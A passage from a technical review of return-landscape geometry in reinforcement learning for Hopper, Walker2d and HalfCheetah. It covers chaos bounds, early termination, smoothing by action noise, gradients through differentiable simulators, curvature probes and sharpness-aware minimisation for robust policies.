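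Take γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.05. Since −ln 0.99 is about 0.01, α is about 0.2. A parameter change of 0.0001 needs about 184 steps to produce completely different behaviour, and 0.99^184 is about 0.16. With K set to 1, the return may therefore shift by about 0.16, roughly 1,600 times the parameter change. A change ten times smaller still allows a shift of 0.10. (The real K for Hopper is unknown, so 0.16 is not a number of points.)

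Heavier discounting removes the problem. With γ = 0.9, −ln γ is about 0.105, which is larger than λ, so discounting reduces the weight of the differences faster than they grow. At the usual γ of 0.99, −ln γ is only 0.01, and Dreamer's exponents on the walker and cheetah are all above it. They correspond to an α of 0.06 to 0.07 on the walker and about 0.3 on the cheetah.

### What the theorem does not prove

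The theorem gives an upper limit on how much the return can change, and smooth functions can satisfy it too. A straight line with a slope of 1 changes by 0.0001 when its input changes by 0.0001, well within the limit of 0.16. Wang and colleagues point out that if the reward is the same in every state, the landscape is flat however chaotic the motion is. A positive exponent alone therefore does not prove that the return has no gradient.

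They also give an example in which the return changes as fast as the limit allows. A point on a line has a position s between −1 and 1. Every step multiplies s by θ > 1 until the point reaches an end and stays there. The cost at each step is the distance from the middle. If the point starts exactly in the middle, it never moves and the cost stays at zero. If it starts a distance δ away, it reaches an end after about ln(1/δ)/ln θ steps, and the cost is 1 at every step from then on.

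Here λ = ln θ, and the total cost is at least γ/(1 − γ) × δ^α. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.05 and δ = 0.0001, this lower bound is about 15.5, out of a possible 100. The cost rises from zero with an infinite slope, so the gradient does not exist at the middle. In another example, a policy parameter supplies the initial push, and the exponent is the same.

So nobody can prove a better general limit under the same assumptions. But the infinite slope in the first example occurs only at the balance point, while a fractal landscape would have to be this irregular almost everywhere. From any other starting position, the moving point reaches the end in a finite number of steps, and a small enough shift changes the cost at most in proportion to the shift.

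Wang and colleagues also note that the return is smooth if the episode is finite and the physics is differentiable. Standard Hopper episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so if contacts were smooth, divergence alone could not produce an infinitely fine fractal, but the slope could still be enormous. With λ = 0.05, the gap between two trajectories can grow by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, in 1,000 steps. Double-precision numbers have only about 16 significant digits, so a parameter change small enough to keep the trajectories close throughout may be too small for the computer to represent, and a training algorithm can't use a gradient that exists only at that scale.

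### The Hopper test

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on Hopper, using a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. They estimated a policy gradient with a noisy policy, moved along it in small steps, and plotted the discounted cost with the noise switched off. The plot was almost straight at γ = 0.8, somewhat rough at 0.9, and jagged throughout at 0.99, which is the pattern the theory predicts.

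Unlike ordinary Hopper training, the test did not reward forward speed. The cost per step was 1.25 minus the torso's height, plus a small penalty for effort. The policy was also untrained, and its weights came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, compared with 0.05 in the paper's pendulum tests. Weights this large probably push most hidden units to their limits and make the torques flip between extremes after tiny changes in the state. The roughness may therefore come partly from the policy's unusually abrupt responses.

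The researchers also estimated smoothness numerically by adding random noise of width σ to the parameters and measuring how the variance of the cost depended on σ. For a function with a bounded slope, the variance shrinks at least as fast as σ², which gives a slope of 2 or more on a log-log plot. Hopper's plot had a slope far below 2. However, this method cannot distinguish chaos from a simple jump, because a single jump in the cost at the starting point would keep the variance from shrinking and give a slope of zero.

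Both measurements used the sum of only the first 1,000 costs. By the paper's argument, this sum is smooth if the physics is differentiable. The plots are therefore good evidence that Hopper's return landscape can look rough at the step sizes tested, but they do not show that the gradient does not exist.

### How early termination creates jumps

Termination can create a true discontinuity even over a short episode. Suppose the torso of the earlier 2 m/s hopper dips to 0.7001 metres at step 100 and recovers. If a minute parameter change lowers the dip to 0.6999 metres, the episode ends there and the return drops from 3,000 to about 300. The jump does not shrink with the parameter change, so no Hölder limit of the kind above can hold there. The theorem by Wang and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming that the physics and the cost are continuous.

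Divergence makes these jumps more common. If λ is 0.05, a change of 0.0001 in the state grows to about 0.015 after 100 steps and 2.2 after 200. A policy that stays well within the limit on one stride may cross it several strides later. Small parameter changes can therefore switch the trajectory repeatedly between crossing the limit and staying within it, producing many cliffs close together.

In *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022) plotted the return landscape for a three-dimensional humanoid by changing a single weight of a trained policy by up to 1 in either direction. Episodes ran for up to 1,000 steps, with early termination. The landscape was jagged and discontinuous, and the gradient they calculated through the physics had a norm above one million. Xu and colleagues name early termination as one source of the discontinuities,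 but contact and the long episodes also affect the plot, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of termination by running the same perturbed policies with the termination rule on and off. Rahn and colleagues found large drops in return on HalfCheetah, which has no such rule, but this is only a rough substitute for that test because HalfCheetah's body and reward also differ from those of Hopper and Walker2d.

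### Why averaging makes the landscape smooth

A policy with random actions can have a smooth expected return even when its deterministic version has cliffs. In a simplified version of the two-parameter hopper, the return is 3,000 while the lean y is below 0.3 and 200 above it. If random actions vary the actual lean with a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected return is about 2,940 at y = 0.2, 1,600 at 0.3, and 260 at 0.4. It declines gradually because increasing y gradually raises the proportion of episodes in which the hopper falls.

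Averaging also flattens short waves much more than long ones. If a landscape contains a wave sin(kx), averaging over normal noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the wave's height by e^(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1, a wave of length 1 keeps 82 per cent of its height, while a wave of length 0.1 keeps about three billionths.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, use the smoothing effect of random actions to explain how policy gradients can work on rough landscapes. For a fixed state and a known value function, they show that increasing the variance of the actions smooths the expected value in the same way that heat diffusion smooths temperature. This does not guarantee that training will find a good policy, because the gradients from different states can cancel.

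In one experiment, a Hopper policy was trained to stand still at four noise levels, with five seeds each. Training went well with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.5, but at 0.005 the landscape was still too rough, and at 5 the noise blurred out too much of it. With the noise off, the landscape was jagged around the initial random policy but smooth around a trained one, so the roughness is not a fixed property of Hopper's body. The landscape around a trained running policy could still be rough, though, because standing rewards a policy for returning to one pose, which suppresses divergence.

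Smoothing can also remove the best solution. To balance a simulated drone with two propellers, a policy must produce nearly equal thrust on both sides, so good policies occupy a very narrow peak. When training began at the optimal policy, performance collapsed after one round and never recovered.

### Why gradients through the simulator can fail

PPO and TRPO estimate the policy gradient from sampled returns. With a differentiable simulator such as Brax, an algorithm can instead calculate the gradient by differentiating through the physics. The calculated gradient is often less noisy, but diverging trajectories and contact can make it much worse.

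Differentiating the return through the simulation multiplies together one matrix per step, each containing the derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. If every step stretches small differences by 5 per cent, 100 steps stretch them by a factor of about 130, and 1,000 steps by about 10²¹. The gradient contains these products, so it can explode even when the expected return is smooth.

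*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on Brax's four-legged Ant. With all random choices fixed, the loss was smooth when computed over a few simulation steps but jagged over many. Averaging over the policy's random actions made it much smoother, but the variance of the simulator's gradients still grew exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging N gradients divides the variance by N, so the number of samples needed for a given accuracy also grows exponentially.

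Contact can cause a different error, in which the gradients agree but are all wrong. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz et al., 2022) explains this with a step function. Suppose a throw scores 1 if the ball clears a wall and 0 if it doesn't, and the policy adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the throw. At the edge, aiming slightly higher raises the chance of clearing the wall, so the expected score has a slope of about 4. But each individual throw falls on a flat part of the step, where the derivative is zero. The simulator's average gradient is therefore zero, and the error can't be detected from the variance, which is also zero.

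Replacing the step with a steep ramp solves this in theory but may not help in practice. If the ramp is 0.0001 wide, its slope is 10,000, and about one throw in 2,500 lands on it. The average gradient over infinitely many throws is correct, but about two in three batches of 1,000 throws miss the ramp entirely and again give a gradient of zero. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. A sampled gradient avoids the problem because it compares the scores of throws on both sides of the edge.

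Stiff contact can also inflate the variance of the simulator's gradients. Many differentiable simulators treat contact as a spring that pushes overlapping bodies apart, and a stiffer spring responds more strongly to a tiny change in position. When Suh and colleagues tested one block pushing another, the simulator's gradients worked better than sampled gradients with a spring constant of 10, but worse with 1,000. The variance of a sampled gradient has an upper limit that depends on the size of the returns, the episode length and the action noise, but not on the derivatives of the physics.

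These tests used springs or explicit collision detection. Suh and colleagues expect simulators that solve an optimisation problem for contact, as MuJoCo does, to have fewer problems with stiffness. They warn that the shapes of the bodies can still cause discontinuities, and leave testing such simulators to future work.

### Shorter horizons and stiffer contacts

One remedy is to differentiate through only a short part of the episode. Xu and colleagues used 32 steps and estimated the later reward with a value network, which made the landscape much smoother for the humanoid. On their Ant task, they tested six horizons from 4 to 128 steps, and those of 16 and 32 steps gave the best rewards. Very short horizons rely too much on the value network, and long ones make the landscape rough again.

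Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation*, chose the cut-off according to contact. They derived a bound on the error in the simulator's gradient. The bound contains the term B^(H−1), where H is the number of steps and B is the largest response of one state to the previous state and action. Over 32 steps, this term is about 19 if B is 1.1, and about 2 billion if B is 2. On their version of Hopper, they stopped each calculation when the derivatives indicated stiff contact. This earned more reward over five seeds than a fixed horizon of 32 steps, which suggests that contact was an obstacle there.

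A 2026 reply to Suh and colleagues tested whether bias or variance does more damage. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, combined the two kinds of gradient and gave the simulator's gradient the weight

V_sampled / (V_sampled + V_simulator)

where each V is a measured variance. If the simulator's gradient has nine times the variance of the sampled one, it gets a weight of 0.1. Their new version computes a separate weight for every time step and every action dimension.

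Variance weighting should fail if hidden bias is the main problem, because a consistently wrong gradient has low measured variance and gets most of the weight. Ordinary variance weighting stalled for this reason in simple friction and ball-hitting tasks. The researchers then made the contacts 50 times stiffer on a differentiable Hopper and 10 times stiffer on Ant. On Hopper, the simulator's gradient alone did worse than the sampled gradient, and an established method for combining them, which had worked with the original contacts, failed to learn. Variance weighting still worked well, and the version with separate weights did best on both bodies. An existing method with an explicit check for bias did no better than ordinary variance weighting, even after tuning.

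On these two bodies, stiff contact seems to degrade gradients mainly by increasing their variance. This result applies to gradients calculated through a simulator with spring-like contacts. It does not measure how rough the return landscape of MuJoCo's Hopper is, or how much of that roughness comes from foot contact.

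## Do the three tasks share the same geometry?

The three tasks share the same geometry only in part. On all three, a small update can cause a sudden failure. But in two studies, a change that smoothed the landscape or stabilised training on Hopper and Walker2d did little for HalfCheetah or made it worse. HalfCheetah differs from the other two in several ways, and most experiments that vary one of these differences at a time measure learning, not geometry.

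### A probe for slope and curvature

Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, introduced a way to measure slope and curvature from returns alone. Starting from parameters θ, they picked a random direction d of length 1 and measured the return at θ + αd and at θ − αd, where α is a small number. Let Δ₊ and Δ₋ be the changes from the return at θ. If the landscape is roughly quadratic over this distance, then

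Δ₊ − Δ₋ = 2α × slope along d

Δ₊ + Δ₋ = α² × curvature along d

A slope changes the return by equal and opposite amounts on the two sides, while curvature changes it by the same amount on both. Adding the two changes therefore cancels the slope, and subtracting one from the other cancels the curvature.

In the earlier two-parameter hopper example, the return at x = 1, y = 0.1 is 2,900. With α = 0.1, a positive step along y gives 2,750 and a negative step gives 2,950, so Δ₊ is −150 and Δ₋ is 50. The slope is −200/0.2 = −1,000 and the curvature is −100/0.01 = −10,000, which match the values from calculus.

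Real returns are noisy, and the noise affects estimates of curvature more than estimates of slope. Ahmed and colleagues averaged 512 episodes per evaluation. If the returns had a standard deviation of 500, the standard error in this example would be about 160 for the slope and about 5,400 for the curvature, so a moderate curvature could go undetected.

Repeating the probe in many directions shows what kind of point θ is. For example, if both changes are negative in every direction, θ is a local maximum. The researchers used about 1,000 evaluations per policy, or roughly half a million episodes. Random sampling can still miss rare directions of improvement, as it did on an artificial function with 10,000 parameters. This is less of a worry for the linear policies in the experiments below, which had 33 weights on Hopper and 102 on each of the other tasks.

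### Noisier policies help on two tasks

Many algorithms add a reward for entropy, a measure of how random the policy's actions are. The usual explanation is that random actions help the agent explore. Ahmed and colleagues asked whether random actions also change the optimisation landscape.

The first experiment used a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. The grid was small enough to compute the gradient exactly, so noisy gradients could not explain why about a quarter of the starting points still led to the worse reward. With an added entropy reward that was gradually withdrawn, none of the runs ended at the worse reward.

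The experiments on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah controlled entropy directly by fixing σ, the standard deviation of the torques, throughout each training run. They used REINFORCE to train linear policies, with large batches so that differences in gradient noise would matter less, and then tested the policies without action noise. Each setting had five seeds.

On Hopper and Walker2d, the best learning rate was ten times higher with σ = 1 than with σ = 0.1. The noisier policies learned faster and reached final returns two to eight times higher. On HalfCheetah, the noisier policies learned only slightly faster, the seed mattered more than σ, and final returns were similar for every σ.

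The learning curves rose faster on Hopper and Walker2d, which a change of units alone would not explain. A change of units could account for the higher learning rate, since a wider bell curve makes a given shift in the mean torque less significant, but it would leave the learning curves the same once the learning rate had been adjusted.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in curvature during training. A constant learning rate has to be low enough for the sharpest curvature the algorithm meets. On the two-parameter ridge, a curvature of 10,000 limited the step size to 0.0002, and a curvature of 1,000 would allow 0.002. If the curvature swings between these values, a constant rate can be no higher than 0.0002. The researchers measured curvature along a direction of improvement during the first few thousand updates. On Hopper, it fluctuated widely when σ was 0 or 0.1 and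 much less when σ was 0.5 or 1. On HalfCheetah, σ made hardly any difference.

The landscape around the final policies followed the same pattern. Hopper policies trained with σ = 0.1 had about three times as many directions of negative curvature as those trained with σ = 1. Without noise, one poor Hopper policy had negative curvature in about 85 per cent of directions, so it was probably near a local maximum. With σ = 1, nearly all the curvatures around the same policy were too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

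Low curvature does not guarantee a path to a better policy, so the researchers also measured the return along a straight line from this policy to a much better one. With σ = 1, the return rose along the whole line. They found similar paths between some other pairs of policies on Hopper and Walker2d, but found none on HalfCheetah.

Some of the flattening on Hopper may be an effect of scale. If heavy noise makes every nearby policy fall within a second, all their returns are low and the differences between them are small. But the noisy landscape must still have been informative, because training on it produced better policies. The earlier account of smoothing fits these results on Hopper and Walker2d. HalfCheetah is harder to interpret, because its landscape may have been smooth enough already, or it may have had features too broad for this much noise to remove.

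Ahmed and colleagues warn that they would have reached a different conclusion about entropy if they had tested only Hopper and Walker2d. Five seeds were too few to measure small effects, but a two- to eightfold gain on two tasks and almost none on the third is a large difference.

### A penalty that steadies Walker2d and unsettles HalfCheetah

The second study, *Moments Matter*, concerns the spread of post-update returns. It used neural networks, PPO and the Brax versions of the tasks, with ten seeds and 60 million training steps.

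The researchers suspected that updates are erratic when the value network, or critic, fails to track what they do to the return. For each task, they sampled 10,000 batches of data, made an update from each, and recorded the new policy's return and the critic's values. The correlation between the two was 0.74 on HalfCheetah, 0.50 on Hopper, 0.49 on the four-legged Ant and 0.20 on Walker2d. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which is about 55 per cent on HalfCheetah and 4 per cent on Walker2d. (The paper defines its measure as a correlation between variances, but its plots and table describe one between the returns and critic values themselves.)

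They then replaced the critic with one that predicts a whole distribution of returns, and changed the advantage to

A ← A − w × kurtosis

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme outcomes are rare but severe. If a hopper earns 300 in 5 per cent of episodes and 3,000 in the rest, the kurtosis is about 18. If it earns 300 in half of them, the kurtosis is 1, the lowest possible value. The penalty therefore targets rare accidents and not unreliability in general.

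The table gives the correlation for each task and the standard deviation of the post-update returns under five methods. Rahn and colleagues proposed the rejection rule. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is.

| | Correlation | PPO | PPO with rejection rule | Distributional critic | Critic with kurtosis penalty | Critic with skewness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.20 | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 | 227 |
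| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 | 142 |
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 | 98 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 | 288 |

The kurtosis penalty cut the spread by about 75 per cent on both Walker2d and Hopper, with comparable final returns. On HalfCheetah, it raised the spread by 56 per cent, and the other three alternatives to ordinary PPO also raised it.

*Moments Matter* takes this as support for its explanation that PPO is stable where the critic tracks the returns. Four tasks are few for such a claim, and Ant fits it poorly. Ant's correlation was lower than HalfCheetah's, but its spread under PPO was less than half as large. Returns differ in size between tasks, so the raw spreads are not strictly comparable. This weakens the objection from Ant, but it also means the spreads cannot confirm the explanation.

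How the penalty works is also unclear. As printed, it depends on the state but not the action, so subtracting it in an ordinary policy gradient only changes the baseline and leaves the expected gradient the same. If the code matches the formula, the benefit must come from the noise in the gradient estimates or from an interaction with PPO's clipping, rather than from steering the policy away from states with high kurtosis. But the measured difference between HalfCheetah and the other tasks does not depend on the explanation.

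### Other ways to group the tasks

In the copying experiment by Rahn and colleagues, the left-tail probabilities of copies and originals correlated far more strongly on HalfCheetah than on Walker2d, with Ant (0.76) and Hopper (0.45) in between. The Hopper figure is harder to interpret because the copies there also matched the originals less closely in average return. HalfCheetah also ranked first and Walker2d last in the correlations between critic and return.

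Other measurements group the tasks differently. In the wide plots by Sullivan and colleagues, the ratio of the variation in returns to their mean was similar for Walker2d and HalfCheetah but different for Hopper. This ratio is a poor guide to geometry, however, because it grows when the mean is close to zero, which happens easily on a task with no survival bonus. Their 18 HalfCheetah agents had very similar landscapes, so the broad shape does not seem to depend on the seed. They did not repeat the plots across agents for Hopper or Walker2d.

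Chaos does not distinguish HalfCheetah from Walker2d either. Young and Pugeault found that, in the Control Suite versions of both tasks, small differences in the starting state made both the movements and the rewards diverge with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer.

### Why might HalfCheetah be different?

Early termination is the most obvious reason the geometry might differ, since only HalfCheetah lacks it. The most direct evidence of its effect on geometry comes from other bodies. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* compares plots with and without termination for an inverted pendulum and a three-dimensional humanoid. Termination removed false peaks on both. The pendulum could otherwise collect some reward by hanging downwards, but termination ended the episode before it got there.

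The same paper shows that termination can also create false peaks. When the pendulum received a penalty at every step, ending the episode early stopped the penalties, and some policies learned to fall. A survival bonus removed this incentive.

HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, but these results suggest that this doesn't simply make its landscape smoother. Xu and colleagues point out that termination adds discontinuities but can make the landscape simpler on a broader scale. Without termination, HalfCheetah may have fewer sharp edges but more broad regions of mediocre policies, such as those that slide the cheetah along on its back. Torque noise would do little to remove such broad regions. This would fit the entropy results, but nobody has tested the explanation.

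Three experiments switched termination off and measured learning instead of the landscape:

- Voelcker and colleagues removed it from Gym's Hopper and ran 30 seeds. SAC earned similar returns, while an algorithm that plans with a learned model struggled.
- In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), TD3 learned to move on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid with termination and failed without it. The researchers had removed the survival bonus from training in both conditions.
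- *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a technique that relabels stored experience according to what the agent actually achieved. On Hopper, switching termination off reduced the technique's harm from 2.86 to 0.51 on a standardised scale. On HalfCheetah, which never terminates, the harm was 4.03.

The results for SAC and TD3 may differ because of the algorithm or the missing bonus, so the effect of termination may depend on the rest of the reward. In the relabelling experiment, termination clearly made things worse on Hopper, but HalfCheetah also had problems without it, so termination cannot be the main difference between the tasks there.

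The survival bonus could explain the entropy results. It probably makes standing still a local maximum on Hopper, as the random-search experiments suggested. With σ = 1, random torques would soon topple a standing hopper, so this maximum should shrink or disappear. HalfCheetah has no survival bonus, so there would be no such maximum for noise to remove. This explanation is plausible, but neither Mania and colleagues nor Ahmed and colleagues measured how the landscape changes when only the bonus changes.

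HalfCheetah's body, with one leg at each end, may also be more stable, though it can still fall. *GEP-PG* (2018) describes a "Gradient Cliff" on HalfCheetah, close to the best policies, where a cheetah that runs too fast may fall and lose much of its return. This observation comes from experience rather than measurement. In versions where neither task ends early, Dreamer's trajectories separated several times more slowly per step on the cheetah than on the walker. This is some evidence that the cheetah's body is more stable, but the reward and the length of a time step may also matter, and none of these studies changed only the body.

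Differences in reward scale cannot easily explain the entropy results, because the comparison is between noise levels on the same task. Multiplying all of HalfCheetah's rewards by ten would divide the best learning rate by ten at every value of σ and leave the ratios unchanged. Scale could matter for the kurtosis penalty, because kurtosis has no units while advantages grow with the rewards. Unless the code rescales the advantages first, the same penalty weight could be negligible on one task and overwhelming on another.

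Episode length may explain why the critic does better on HalfCheetah. Every HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return depends on how well the cheetah runs. On Walker2d, the critic also has to predict whether and when the body will fall. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports a related test in which treating the time limit as an interruption, rather than as the end of all future reward, helped most on HalfCheetah and Ant, where episodes reach the limit more often. The handling of episode endings therefore affects the tasks differently, but the test did not measure the landscape.

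Ahmed and colleagues left open which features of a task make its landscape difficult. Researchers could use their probe to test two candidates on Hopper by switching off termination and the survival bonus, first separately and then together. If noisier policies stopped helping once the bonus was gone, standing still to collect it would be the likely explanation. The reverse test on HalfCheetah needs more care because the control penalty can give a poor policy negative reward at every step. Adding termination without a bonus could therefore teach it to fall as soon as possible.

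## Do policies in flat regions of the landscape cope better with changed conditions?

Policies in flat regions may cope better with changed conditions, and the best evidence comes from these three tasks. In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) modified PPO to find flat regions. The resulting policies handled noisy torques and a heavier torso much better than policies trained with ordinary PPO. But the accompanying proof covers only some torque errors, and the new policies also scored higher without disturbances, so flatness may not fully explain the improvement.

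### Why flatness might help

A small change ε in a policy's parameters shifts its average torques in state s by about J(s)ε, where J(s) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the average torques with respect to the parameters. If the random spread of the torques stays fixed, the altered policy acts exactly like the original with that shift added to its torques. So if the altered policy earns the same return, the original can tolerate that torque error.

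Lee and Yoon turn this into a proposition. They call a maximum flat with radius E if the expected return stays exactly the same for every parameter change of length up to E, and falls for some longer change. A policy is action-robust with radius Δ if the return stays the same for every action error of length up to Δ. They conclude that a flat maximum gives an action-robust policy, where

Δ ≤ ‖J‖E + terms of order E²

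and ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a parameter change.

This is an upper limit on Δ, but a guarantee needs a lower limit. Suppose that changing one parameter shifts a hopper's thigh torque by 10 times as much, and changing another shifts the foot torque by 0.1 times as much. With E = 0.1, parameter changes inside the flat region can shift the thigh torque by up to 1, but the foot torque by only 0.01. The formula gives a limit of about 1, but the flatness doesn't show whether the policy can tolerate a foot torque error of 0.5.

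Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the argument with two corrections. They let the return fall slightly within the radius, which is more realistic than an exactly level region. They also assume that the Jacobian has full row rank, so that for any shift in the actions, some parameter change produces it. The hopper in the example already meets this condition, but its foot torque still has a tiny margin.

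The argument works best for steady errors, such as a motor that always pushes slightly too hard, because a single small parameter change also shifts the torques in nearly the same way whenever the body is in nearly the same state. It works less well for random noise, which can push the thigh forwards on one stride and backwards at the same point on the next, since no single small parameter change would do that.

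The argument applies even less to a heavier torso. Hopper can move in six ways (forwards, upwards, in pitch and at three joints) but has only three motors. Extra mass changes how the whole body responds to forces, and errors in three torques generally cannot reproduce that change. A slippery floor raises the same problem. Lee and Yoon argue only informally that changed physics leads to changed rewards, which a policy at a flat maximum should tolerate. But that maximum was flat under the original physics, and a heavier body has a different landscape.

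### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2021 for supervised learning. It looks for parameters whose worst close neighbour still does well:

minimise over θ: max L(θ + ε), over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

L is the loss, which here means the return with its sign reversed, and ρ is the size of the neighbourhood. In practice, Lee and Yoon use PPO's surrogate objective to define L. Each update has two steps:

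1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at θ, and move a distance ρ in the direction that makes the loss worse: ε = ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at θ + ε, go back to θ, and take the step there: θ ← θ − α∇L(θ + ε), where α is the learning rate.

Suppose a landscape has a narrow peak, where the return is 3,000 − 5,000y², and a broad one, where it is 2,900 − 50y², with y the distance from the top. With ρ = 0.2, the lowest return within ρ of the top is 2,800 for the narrow peak and 2,898 for the broad one, so SAM's objective favours the broad peak. With ρ = 0.1, the figures are 2,950 and 2,899.5, so it favours the narrow peak.

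Lee and Yoon set ρ to 0.01 on Hopper and 0.008 on the other two tasks. Their Hopper policy has about 9,300 parameters, so a perturbation of length 0.01 moves a typical weight by about 0.0001, roughly a third of one Adam step at their initial learning rate. SAM therefore perturbs the policy only slightly, though in the most damaging direction. On Hopper, ρ values of 0.005 and below gave little benefit over PPO, and values of 0.05 and above made training unstable.

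### The locomotion experiments

Lee and Yoon used the v3 versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with five seeds and 100 evaluation runs for each test. They compared SAM+PPO (PPO with SAM) to ordinary PPO and to two algorithms designed for robustness. RARL trains the agent against an adversary that disturbs it. RNAC optimises for the worst case within a set of possible dynamics. They trained SAM+PPO only under normal conditions, with the same settings as PPO apart from ρ.

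After training, the researchers added random noise to the torques, scaled the torso's mass by factors of 0.5 to 1.5, and scaled the friction by factors of 0.4 to 1.6. The table shows average returns before and after three of these disturbances: noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, a torso 20 per cent heavier, and friction 12 per cent lower.

| Disturbance | Task | PPO | RNAC | RARL | SAM+PPO |
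|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torque noise | HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 | 5,484 → 2,014 | 4,996 → 3,412 | 6,523 → 4,949 |
| | Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 | 3,445 → 1,321 | 2,819 → 1,645 | 3,766 → 2,312 |
| | Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 | 4,147 → 652 | 4,020 → 764 | 5,129 → 2,033 |
| Heavier torso | HalfCheetah | 4,837 → 3,865 | 5,485 → 4,844 | 6,561 → 6,016 | 6,562 → 6,210 |
| | Hopper | 3,215 → 1,556 | 3,303 → 1,759 | 3,136 → 3,078 | 3,499 → 3,508 |
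| | Walker2d | 4,957 → 782 | 4,373 → 741 | 4,393 → 4,343 | 5,205 → 5,284 |
| Lower friction | HalfCheetah | 4,723 → 4,774 | 5,446 → 5,422 | 6,560 → 6,516 | 6,562 → 6,539 |
| | Hopper | 3,075 → 1,580 | 3,653 → 679 | 3,136 → 2,161 | 3,500 → 2,728 |
| | Walker2d | 4,996 → 4,756 | 4,438 → 3,844 | 4,426 → 2,828 | 5,073 → 5,134 |

SAM+PPO has the highest score under disturbance in every row. It also scores higher than PPO without disturbance in every row, by 37 per cent on HalfCheetah in the noise test, so part of its lead does not come from robustness. The share of undisturbed return that each method keeps is a fairer comparison. Under torque noise, SAM+PPO kept 76 per cent on HalfCheetah against PPO's 31 per cent, 61 against 46 on Hopper, and 40 against 12 on Walker2d, so its higher starting score does not explain its whole lead.

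The advantage has limits. In a separate Hopper test with friction 24 per cent above normal, SAM+PPO's score fell from 3,588 to 1,571, although the other three algorithms all scored below 900.

Lee and Yoon also checked that SAM had found flatter regions. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian fell from about 15,200 to 276 on HalfCheetah, from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2d, and from 131 to 81 on Hopper. If flatness caused the robustness, Hopper should have gained least, because its curvature fell least. It did gain least under torque noise, the disturbance closest to the proof, but with a heavier torso the share of return kept rose from 48 to 100 per cent on Hopper and only from 80 to 95 on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah had less room to improve, and three tasks are too few to be sure, but something other than the measured curvature probably helped with the extra mass.

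The table has no error margins, and RARL's undisturbed score on HalfCheetah is 4,996 in one test and about 6,560 in the others, although the undisturbed task should be the same in all of them. SAM had a similar benefit under torque noise in a repeat with TRPO. On HalfCheetah, the return fell from 5,502 to 3,975 with SAM and from 4,805 to 1,502 without it. But the published TRPO figures for mass and friction are identical to PPO's, presumably through a copying mistake, so they add no evidence.

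Another experiment added noise to the rewards during training and then tested the policies under normal conditions. SAM+PPO lost less than PPO on all three tasks. On HalfCheetah, for example, it lost 540 points, compared with 1,132 for PPO. This shows that SAM+PPO training is more robust to unreliable rewards, which is different from a finished policy performing well under changed conditions.

SAM needs two gradient computations per update, but it took little more time than PPO to reach a return of 3,000 on Hopper. SAM took 590 seconds, compared with 547 seconds for PPO and 2,411 for RARL.

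A stronger test of flatness would compare policies that earn the same return when undisturbed but lie in regions of different roughness. The bent and upright hoppers that Rahn and colleagues found would be good candidates.

### The same policy can look flat or sharp

The main objection is that rescaling a network's ReLU units, which leaves every torque unchanged, can change its measured sharpness. Take a network with one such unit:

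torque = b × max(0, a × o)

where o is an observation and a and b are weights. A network with a = 1 and b = 1 is the same policy as one with a = 10 and b = 0.1, so the two must cope equally well with a heavy torso or a slippery floor.

Suppose that the return near the best policy is 3,000 − 500(ab − 1)². The sharpness of the two networks then differs greatly.

| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
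|---|---|---|
| Return | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Return after adding 0.1 to b | 2,995 | 2,500 |
| Largest curvature, 1,000(a² + b²) | 2,000 | about 100,000 |
| Curvature along b, multiplied by b² | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, explain that such rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp. SAM could also lower the curvature by rebalancing weights without changing the gait.

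The objection applies less directly to the locomotion networks, which use hyperbolic tangent units. Multiplying the input of such a unit by 10 does not multiply its output by 10, so the trick is no longer exact. It still works approximately when the inputs are small, and the Hessian eigenvalues that Lee and Yoon report still depend on the size of the weights.

Their proposition accounts for rescaling better than their measurements do. At an observation of 1, a torque error of 0.1 corresponds to a parameter change of about 0.07 in the first network and 0.01 in the second. The Jacobian's norm is about 1.4 in the first and 10 in the second, so its product with the parameter change, ‖J‖E, is about 0.1 for both.

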